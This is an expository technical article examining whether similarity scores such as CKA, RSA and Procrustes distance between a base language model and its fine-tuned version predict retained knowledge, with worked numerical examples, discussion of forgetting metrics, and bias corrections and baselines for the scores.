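# Whether representational similarity between base and fine-tuned language models predicts retained knowledge

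## The claim and the terms it uses

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, write in an unfamiliar programming language or work through mathematics problems. The model often loses something in the process. Researchers call the loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting where it is severe. One way to look for it is to run the same sentences through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations inside. The claim at issue is that this comparison tells a developer what the model has kept: if the fine-tuned model's hidden states still resemble those of the base model, it still knows what the base model knew. (The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study, even if someone had already tuned it to follow instructions.)

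The idea that representational similarity predicts retained knowledge predates chat models. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on one task and then on a second, and used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1, to measure how much each layer's representations changed in between. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, described how researchers had come to interpret such scores, taking high CKA to mean little forgetting. For language models, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, call internal representations "reliable proxies" of learned knowledge.

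If representational similarity predicted retained knowledge, researchers could check for forgetting without writing test questions. Nobody can list everything a language model knows, and a test of some facts is a poor guide to the rest, because a model can remember one US president and forget another. A similarity score needs only unlabelled text and a copy of each model. It also avoids a problem with benchmark accuracy, which can mix a real loss of capability with a mismatch of answer format. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives this problem as its reason for examining representations.

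### Hidden states and what fine-tuning does to them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its work as often the transformation of features and the retrieval of facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ

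$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is the hidden state, or hidden representation. At the top, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model normalises the last hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

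A fact is stored in the model's weights and can appear in a hidden state only when the input elicits it. The final matrix comes after every hidden state, so changing only that matrix could alter the model's answers while leaving every similarity score at its maximum.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. For the same input, any difference in the hidden state at layer 10 must come from weight changes at or below layer 10. How the weights change depends on the training signal, and there are three main kinds of signal.

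In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, in which the model learns to predict each next token of a text that somebody else wrote.

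Preference training uses judgements, made by people or another model, about which of two whole answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs but no explicit reward model, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

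Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences. *RLSR* (2025) describes rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that the model learns from its own generations. RLHF is therefore both preference training, because of its data, and reinforcement learning, because of its method.

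All of these can change the form of an answer without changing the fact in it. Lambert prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about John McCain, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. A strict scorer could easily mistake this difference in form for a difference in knowledge.

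### Measuring what a model has kept

Retention is the share of the base model's abilities and knowledge that the fine-tuned model keeps. What counts as kept depends on which kind of forgetting is meant. Behavioural forgetting is the loss of correct outputs that the base model used to give, while representational forgetting is the loss of the information in the hidden representations that supported those outputs. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the notion of representational forgetting is not yet well established and that researchers measure it in several ways.

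Representational similarity can be low when knowledge is retained and high when it is lost. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) studies machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of training data's influence from a model. It proves that a classifier can match a reference model's output on every example in the dataset while its representations have a different distribution. The reference is a model retrained without the unwanted data, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model could give every answer the base model gave and still get a low similarity score.

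The most common measure of behavioural forgetting is average accuracy on a benchmark. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and tracked its mean score on three tests of science and general knowledge. An average can hide forgetting because gains cancel losses. If a hundred answers change from right to wrong and another hundred from wrong to right, the score stays the same.

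Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count item by item. Forgetting is the fraction of questions that the model got right before and wrong after. The opposite flip, from wrong to right, they call backward transfer. Guessing muddies both counts: two models that toss a coin on two-option questions will show 25% forgetting between them, though neither ever knew anything. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. A guess fails with probability $(k-1)/k$, so an accuracy of $a$ contains a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of lucky hits. The flips to expect from luck alone are the lucky hits before, times the errors after:

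$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

Take a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with no answer turning from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Luck accounts for (0.2 ÷ 3) × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from their own formula.)

Harmon and colleagues applied the count to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks, treating under 10% as low forgetting and 10–20% as moderate. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst in questions of culture and general knowledge, alongside clear gains in mathematics. Training base models on reasoning traces caused about as much forgetting and produced larger gains. Forgetting was mostly lower in larger models. Overall, it was much milder than the older literature on sequential training would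 suggest. Models trained heavily on code reasoning were outliers with consistently high forgetting, but when the researchers read the individual answers, they found one model replying with a number where the test required a letter, and others burying the answer inside Python code. They used a language model as a judge to allow for this, and they say that their measure may record a failure to draw the knowledge out rather than a loss of it.

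Loss on old data is a more sensitive measure. It is calculated from the probability the model gives to each token of text like that in its original training, so it shows weakening well before any answer changes. Marek and colleagues convert this loss into an equivalent amount of training data, so a model at 90% predicts its old data as well as if it had trained on 10% fewer tokens. They also define forgetting as any change in the model's outputs on prior data, which is stricter than retention because it also counts improvements.

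To measure representational forgetting, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from frozen hidden states. Davari and colleagues fit the best linear classifier for the old task before and after the new training, and treat the drop in accuracy as the loss. They justify this with a thought experiment. Shuffling the order of the features that feed an image classifier's output layer would make accuracy on the old task collapse, but no information would be lost, and a newly fitted classifier could still use all of it.

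Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it, and that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent. Testing use requires an intervention, such as deleting the probe's direction from the hidden state and checking whether the answers get worse. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

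The remaining measure is the speed of relearning, which psychologists of memory call savings. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts and compared them with control facts, for which the model had seen the same names and answer words but never the pairing. After training on other facts, the model relearned the taught facts faster than it learned the controls. Prior learning cut the updates needed for restoration by about 18% relative to the number needed for a fact the model had never seen. The effect appeared with all three random seeds, but the model still partly retained the taught facts when relearning began. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the same idea to speech models, counting the training steps they need to regain a set accuracy in an earlier language.

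These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model has learned that the composer Ilse Varnholt came from the town of Corrow, and a developer then fine-tunes it on legal contracts. When asked for her home town, the fine-tuned model answers "Tarn Abbey".

- The item count records one fact forgotten.
- The benchmark average has not moved, because the model now gets some other composer right.
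- The probability of "Corrow" in an old article about Varnholt has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. That adds 1.1 nats of loss on a single token, and about 0.001 per token over an article of a thousand.
- A probe trained on other composers' home towns still picks Corrow from the hidden state at the end of her name.
- Two updates restore the right answer, where a fact new to the model takes five.

A model that can't recall where Varnholt came from has forgotten the fact for the purposes of a user who needs the answer today, but not really for those of a developer deciding whether to teach the fact again from scratch. The timing of the test also matters. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained transformers on invented biographies. Recall of one group of people collapsed during fine-tuning, then partly returned while training continued only on other people.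 Accuracy at a single moment could not have shown whether the facts were hidden or gone.

### Two senses of "alignment"

The literature uses "alignment" for two unrelated things. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines representational alignment as a measure of agreement between the representations of two learning agents. One of the agents in that work is typically a human. Here both are language models, and aligning them means training or merging so that the hidden states of one stay close to those of the other. Value alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) treats separately, is the goal of building models that accord with human values, and preference training is a common way to pursue it. A model can become more aligned with human values while its representations move away from the base model's, so "alignment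 causes forgetting" and "alignment prevents forgetting" may both be true.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, attribute many drops in performance to a loss of "task alignment", roughly the connection between what a model has stored and the task it is given.

### The three links in the claim

A high similarity score implies retained knowledge only if the score tracks information in the hidden states, the information is the knowledge in question, and the fine-tuned model still uses it.

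The score tracks information only if it falls when information is lost and stays steady when the hidden states are merely rearranged. It also has to distinguish damage from improvement. Davari and colleagues criticize CKA for failing to do this, because later training sometimes improves features for an old task, and CKA drops as it would after a harmful change.

Whether the similarity score covers the relevant information depends on the sentences compared. Hidden states for a clause about contract law contain nothing about Ilse Varnholt, so two models can match perfectly on them even if only one links her to the town of Corrow. Sentences that mention her are better, but the hidden state at her name also carries grammar, topic and the fact that she is a composer. All of that may survive fine-tuning and keep the score high after the model has lost the link to Corrow.

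If retained knowledge means knowledge that a model still uses, the claim is about behaviour as well as representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning small transformers on part of an artificial grammar they had already learned. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but the hidden states that encoded those rules stayed nearly unchanged for far longer. A similarity score taken in that interval would have accurately reflected the representations but given a wrong prediction of the models' output. The seriousness of that error depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. If the aim was to keep a skill, the skill is missing from the output but may be easy to recover. If the aim was to remove a dangerous skill, Luo and colleagues point out that the representations behind it may remain after it disappears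 from the output.

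## How the hidden states of two models are compared

Every similarity score begins with two matrices, one from each model, whose rows correspond to the same inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set the problem out this way in a survey of more than thirty measures. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the steps are:

1. Choose $n$ inputs, usually sentences or prompts, and give both models exactly the same tokens.
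2. For each input, take the hidden state at one token position, or average the hidden states over several tokens.
3. Do this at the same layer of both models. The base model's vectors become the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned model's the rows of $Y$. Each matrix has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the layer, often a few thousand.
4. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the $n$ inputs.
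5. Compute a score from $X$ and $Y$.
6. Repeat at every layer.

Giving both models identical tokens matters because chat models usually expect special formatting around a prompt. If a researcher adds that formatting for the fine-tuned model only, some of the difference in hidden states will come from the formatting.

Researchers have no standard choice of which token's hidden state to compare. In a model that generates text from left to right, each hidden state can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average over all tokens except padding and special markers. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, slide a three-token window along the text. Averaging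 makes the result depend less on the last word, but it dilutes anything found at a single position. If the link between the invented composer Ilse Varnholt and the town of Corrow shows up only in the hidden state at the end of her name, averaging over a twenty-token sentence shrinks any change there to a twentieth of its size. The last token of a person's name is therefore a better place to look for lost facts about them.

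Centring removes any component that the hidden states for all inputs share. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every hidden state, perhaps because the model now tends to write formally whatever the input, that vector would not affect the centred matrices.

### Scores that match each input with itself

The most direct approach is to measure how far each input's hidden state has moved. Mean cosine similarity uses the angle between the old vector and the new one:

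$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

The mean cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when every vector points in the same direction in both models. Changes in vector length don't affect it, even if they differ from one vector to another.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel turns a distance into a similarity. Applied to each old vector and its replacement, it gives

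$$\text{mean RBF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 only if no vector has changed, and it approaches 0 as the vectors move apart. How quickly it falls depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$, which the researcher chooses, so a value of 0.8 means little without $\sigma$.

Procrustes distance also matches each input with itself, but only after turning one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible:

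$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The distance is 0 if a rotation or reflection maps one set exactly onto the other, and it has no upper limit. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) first rescales the matrices so that uniform scaling doesn't affect the distance either. When both matrices are scaled to $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F = 1$, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2, the range that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives. A related score, aligned cosine similarity, is the mean cosine between corresponding vectors after the best rotation is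 applied.

### Scores that compare the inputs with one another

The hidden states of two models can form the same pattern for the same sentences but in different coordinates. Researchers measure the similarity between the hidden states for every pair of sentences within each model, then compare the two tables of similarities. This lets them detect a shared pattern without searching for a rotation that aligns the two models.

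Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed this method in neuroscience in 2008, under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA). With $\delta$ as the chosen measure of distance between two vectors,

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\Big(\big[\delta(x_i,x_j)\big]_{i<j},\ \big[\delta(y_i,y_j)\big]_{i<j}\Big)$$

The outer function $\rho_S$ is Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. RSA therefore ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 if the distances have the same rank order in both models. If $\delta$ is Euclidean distance, RSA does not change when a model's hidden states are all rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled or shifted by the same vector.

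RSA originally used a different distance, one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors, though Klabunde and colleagues note that its inventors also suggested Euclidean distance. Wu and Khosla use the Pearson version, as do Ye and colleagues. Rotating a layer can change this distance, because Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates, and that average depends on where the axes lie. Papers that report RSA may therefore differ in whether a rotated layer counts as changed.

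CKA compares tables of inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the comparison of neural networks from earlier work on kernels. Their starting point is an identity. If one multiplies the two tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ entry by entry and adds up the products, the total equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, the sum of squared inner products between every column of $Y$ and every column of $X$. Agreement about which inputs are alike is thus the same quantity as overlap between the two models' features. Dividing by each matrix's agreement with itself gives linear CKA:

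$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two centred tables match up to a constant factor. It ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and centring makes it ignore a common shift as well. (Ramasesh and colleagues and *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* both print the norms in the denominator squared. This must be a slip, since two identical matrices would not then score 1.)

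The general form of CKA replaces inner products with any kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Write $K$ and $L$ for the two models' kernel tables and $H$ for the matrix that centres them. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the agreement between the tables, and CKA normalises it:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

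With an RBF kernel, a small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on inputs that are close together. Unlike the mean RBF score above, RBF CKA doesn't change when a model's hidden states are rotated, because its kernel only compares inputs within the same model. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so uniform scaling doesn't change the score either. They found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

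CKNNA, short for centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment, restricts the comparison to near neighbours. It comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that capable models are converging on shared representations. For each input, find the $k$ closest others in each model. Let $M_X$ and $M_Y$ be tables with a 1 for each neighbour and a 0 elsewhere, and let $A=M_X\odot M_Y$ keep only the neighbours that both models share, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the form that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give,

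$$\mathrm{CKNNA}_k=\frac{\langle H(A\odot K)H,\ H(A\odot L)H\rangle_F}{\lVert H(M_X\odot K)H\rVert_F\,\lVert H(M_Y\odot L)H\rVert_F}$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the tables of inner products and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of entry-by-entry products. The score is 0 if the models share no neighbours, and 1 if the neighbours and the relative sizes of their inner products all match. Distant pairs play no part, so two clusters of sentences could drift apart without affecting it. When $k$ grows to cover every input, CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA. A simpler relative, mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap, is just the average fraction of neighbours that the models share.

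SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) is the most permissive of these measures. It first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, usually enough to cover 99% of the variance. It then looks for a weighted sum of the base model's directions and a weighted sum of the fine-tuned model's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, and repeats the search for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. The score is the mean of the resulting correlations, from 0 to 1:

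$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

SVCCA without its reduction step is plain CCA, whose similarity score stays the same under any invertible linear map of the hidden states, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. With the reduction step, the score stays the same only if the stretching doesn't change which directions are kept.

Some similarity measures ignore invertible linear maps, on the grounds that the next layer could undo them, so the network need not behave differently. Kornblith and colleagues reply that when a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, such a measure gives every full-rank representation the same score. With 1,000 sentences and a layer 4,096 wide, plain CCA would generally find a perfect match between any two models. Kornblith and colleagues add that stretching a representation affects training,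 since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most.

### Four inputs worked by hand

Take a layer with two coordinates and four inputs. Fine-tuning swaps the coordinates and does nothing else:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\10&-1\\-10&1\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\-1&10\\1&-10\\-1&-10\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column has mean zero, so centring changes nothing. Each vector has length $\sqrt{101}$. For the first input, the old and new vectors have an inner product of 10 + 10 = 20, so their cosine is 20/101, or about 0.2. The other three cosines are about −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, so the mean cosine is 0.

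For linear CKA the three products are

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&400\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\400&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of each matrix add up to 160,016. The numerator is therefore 160,016, the denominator is $\sqrt{160{,}016}\times\sqrt{160{,}016}$, and CKA is exactly 1.

RSA on Euclidean distances leads to the same conclusion. In both models, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, as are inputs 3 and 4. Inputs 1 and 3 are 20 apart, as are inputs 2 and 4, and the other two pairs are about 20.1 apart. No distance has changed, so RSA is 1.

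The table also includes three other changes to the same base vectors. Mean cosine and mean RBF use the raw vectors, and the other scores use centred ones. The Procrustes column shows the squared distance after scaling both matrices to norm 1, so 0 means a perfect match.

| Change to every base vector | Mean cosine | Mean RBF (σ = 20) | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean | Procrustes | CKNNA (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
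| Swap the coordinates | 0 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double the length | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add (0, 30) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 20 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0 |

SVCCA would be 1 in every row. The first coordinate carries 400/404 of the base model's variance, just over 99%, so the reduction step drops the second coordinate, and the first can still be matched after each change. The mean RBF score for the swap is 0.78 only because $\sigma$ is 20, the median distance between the base vectors. At $\sigma=5$ it would be 0.02.

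RSA with Pearson distances also gives 1 for the swap, because reordering a vector's coordinates does not change their average. Rotating the four base vectors by 45 degrees does change the averages, and RSA falls to −0.5 with Pearson distances but stays at 1 with Euclidean distances.

### Why a fine-tuned model's coordinates matter

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to find matching layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. It is right to ignore rotation for that purpose. Ramasesh and colleagues point out that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, so the 50th coordinate of one network is unrelated to the 50th coordinate of another. Kornblith and colleagues add that if the starting weights favour no direction, training is just as likely to produce a representation as a rotated copy of it. A low mean cosine between two such networks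 would show only that they started from different random weights.

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it inherits the base model's coordinates, and its later layers have already learned to read particular information from particular coordinates. Suppose that in the four-input example the large coordinate separates composers from painters, the small one separates the living from the dead, and the next layer reads a person's profession from the first coordinate. In the base model, that layer receives 10, 10, −10, −10. After the swap it receives 1, −1, 1, −1, which is a weak signal about who is alive. CKA is still 1, and a newly fitted probe would still recover everyone's profession, but the next layer would not, because it still reads the first coordinate.

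Low cosine similarity doesn't prove damage either. If fine-tuning rotates a layer's hidden states $X$ by $Q$ and changes the next layer's weights from $W$ to $Q^\top W$, then $(XQ)(Q^\top W)=XW$, so the next layer computes exactly what it did before. A real training run is unlikely to rotate a whole layer this way, since everything that uses the layer's output would have to change to match. Smaller rotations involving a few directions are more plausible.

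Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only changes that make no difference in the case at hand. Their example is word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where it makes no sense to treat a rotated copy as equivalent. A fine-tuned language model falls somewhere between that case and two separately trained networks, because its axes need not have readable meanings but its later layers depend on them.

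It therefore makes sense to report both a score that depends on coordinates and one that ignores rotation. *RL's Razor* includes scores of the first type, the L1 and L2 distances between activations. Procrustes distance can supply both types if it is calculated once without rotation and once with the best rotation. For the swap, the squared distance between the scaled matrices is 2 without rotation and 0 with it, so the whole change is a reflection. If allowing rotation barely reduced the distance, the layer's internal pattern would itself have changed.

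### How inputs, sample size and layers move the score

The same pair of models can get quite different scores on different sentences. Wu and Khosla measured this with RSA on 16 language models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They built groups of sentences that shared one property and calculated RSA within each group. The average was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences, 0.52 among prompts that posed the same task in different words, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. These models had mostly been trained separately, so the values are weak evidence of how similar a base model is to its fine-tuned copy. But the choice of sentences alone changed the average by as much as 0.19, which is enough to change a conclusion about forgetting.

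Comparing models on varied text mostly tests whether they separate topics. Wu and Khosla found an RSA score of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. When they weighted it towards pairs that lay close together, the score fell to about 0.31 for neighbourhoods covering 20% of the sentences and about 0.10 for those covering 0.5%. The models' representations matched much more closely on which texts were far apart than on how similar texts were arranged.

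For factual knowledge, similar sentences matter most, so one sentence about Ilse Varnholt among 999 on other subjects would be of little use. A thousand sentences of the same form, each naming a different composer, would be better. Centring would remove most of what the composers have in common, and a larger share of what remained would reflect differences between them, including their home towns.

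The number of sentences matters too, because ordinary CKA is biased upwards when the layer is wide and the inputs are few. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. For two matrices of the same width it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

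Two noise matrices of width 4,096 would score about 0.89 on 500 inputs, 0.45 on 5,000 and 0.08 on 50,000. Real hidden states vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level should be lower, but it has to be measured.

The cause is the diagonal of each table, where every input meets itself. Those entries are large in a wide layer whether or not the two models agree about anything. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero, giving $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$, and replaces HSIC throughout with

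$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The result can range from −1 to 1 and stays near 0 for unrelated matrices of any width.

Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling barely lowered ordinary CKA for the fMRI recordings and did not lower it at all for the MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data.

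The bias does less harm when a researcher ranks several fine-tuned versions of one base model, because they all have the same width and can be run on the same inputs. It can badly distort a comparison between a small model and a large one, or between results from two papers that used different numbers of sentences.

Scores based on neighbours have a much lower chance level. Gröger and colleagues prove that mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between unrelated representations averages $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, whatever the representations' width. This is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The score still depends on $k$ and $n$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the overlap must approach 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs. If $k$ is fixed and inputs are added, the nearest neighbours get closer, so a high score requires the two models' representations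 to match on finer differences.

Choosing which layers to compare is simpler for a base model and its fine-tuned version than for unrelated models, because layer 10 of one corresponds to layer 10 of the other. Wu and Khosla use the second-to-last layer for their main results, while Ye and colleagues use the middle one. Gröger and colleagues warn about a third practice, common with unrelated models, of comparing every pair of layers and reporting the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be high even if the models have nothing in common. The same problem arises, on a smaller scale, if a researcher calculates 32 same-layer scores and reports only the layer that best predicted retention. It is safer to choose the layer in advance or report the scores for every layer.

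Gröger and colleagues re-examined a prominent finding that had appeared to show CKA between language and vision models rising as the language models became more capable. Across 204 model pairs, correcting for the effects of width and layer selection lowered the correlation between linear CKA and capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This is compatible with Wu and Khosla's finding of weaker agreement among near neighbours, because agreement can be low and still rise with capability.

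### Baselines to report

A CKA of 0.95 between a base model and its fine-tuned version is hard to interpret without knowing the CKA of other model pairs on the same inputs.

Shuffling gives the chance level. The researcher keeps $X$ as it is, puts the rows of $Y$ in random order so that each sentence meets the wrong partner, and recalculates the score, perhaps 200 times. Gröger and colleagues take the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of these scores exceed and rescale the real score so that chance becomes 0:

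$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

If $\tau$ were 0.89, a raw CKA of 0.95 would become 0.55. When the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffled run must also take the maximum over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this and applies the same random order to every layer, so that rows still match across each model's own layers. If every token has its own row, the shuffle must account for the grouping of tokens into sentences, for example by moving whole sentences, because tokens from one sentence are not independent samples.

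A fine-tuned model can beat the shuffled baseline very easily. Fine-tuning would have to change the model almost completely before its hidden state for a sentence was no closer to the base model's than a randomly chosen hidden state.

A more demanding comparison uses an untrained model, which has the same design as the base model but random weights. It has no learned knowledge, yet it gives related hidden states to sentences that share many words, because the same token always enters as the same vector. Its similarity to the base model therefore shows how much agreement comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. Debiasing can't remove this agreement, since the resemblance between the sentences is real. If the untrained model scored 0.60 against the base model, a model that had kept none of its knowledge would score 0.60 rather than 0.

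Fine-tuning the same base model twice on the same data, with a different random seed to change the order of the examples, shows how much the similarity score varies by chance. Suppose the two runs score 0.93 and 0.90 against the base model. A rival training method that scores 0.94 has not yet been shown to stay closer to the base model, because its lead over the higher-scoring run is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same method. Researchers can also score the two runs against each other. If the runs resemble each other more than either resembles the base model, at least part of the change from the base model is a consistent effect of the training data. Otherwise, much of the change may come from the random seed.

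## What a similarity score misses and what it exaggerates

A similarity score can be far above every baseline and still fail to track the information in the hidden states. Linear CKA, the version most researchers use, can stay high when a piece of information is completely lost, and it can drop sharply after a change that loses no information. An example with four vectors is enough to show both problems.

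### An erased distinction and a rescaled one

Take the base vectors from the earlier example, (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). As before, the first coordinate separates composers from painters and the second the living from the dead. Suppose fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to zero for everyone. A living composer and a dead one now have the same hidden state, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart. The products that go into linear CKA are

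$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{160{,}000}{\sqrt{160{,}016}\times 400}=0.99995$$

Now suppose that fine-tuning instead divides the first coordinate by ten and multiplies the second by ten, giving (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). Nothing is lost. The sign of the first coordinate still gives the profession, and the sign of the second still shows who is alive. But $Y^\top X$ now has 40 in both diagonal places, and

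$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{40^2+40^2}{160{,}016}=0.02$$

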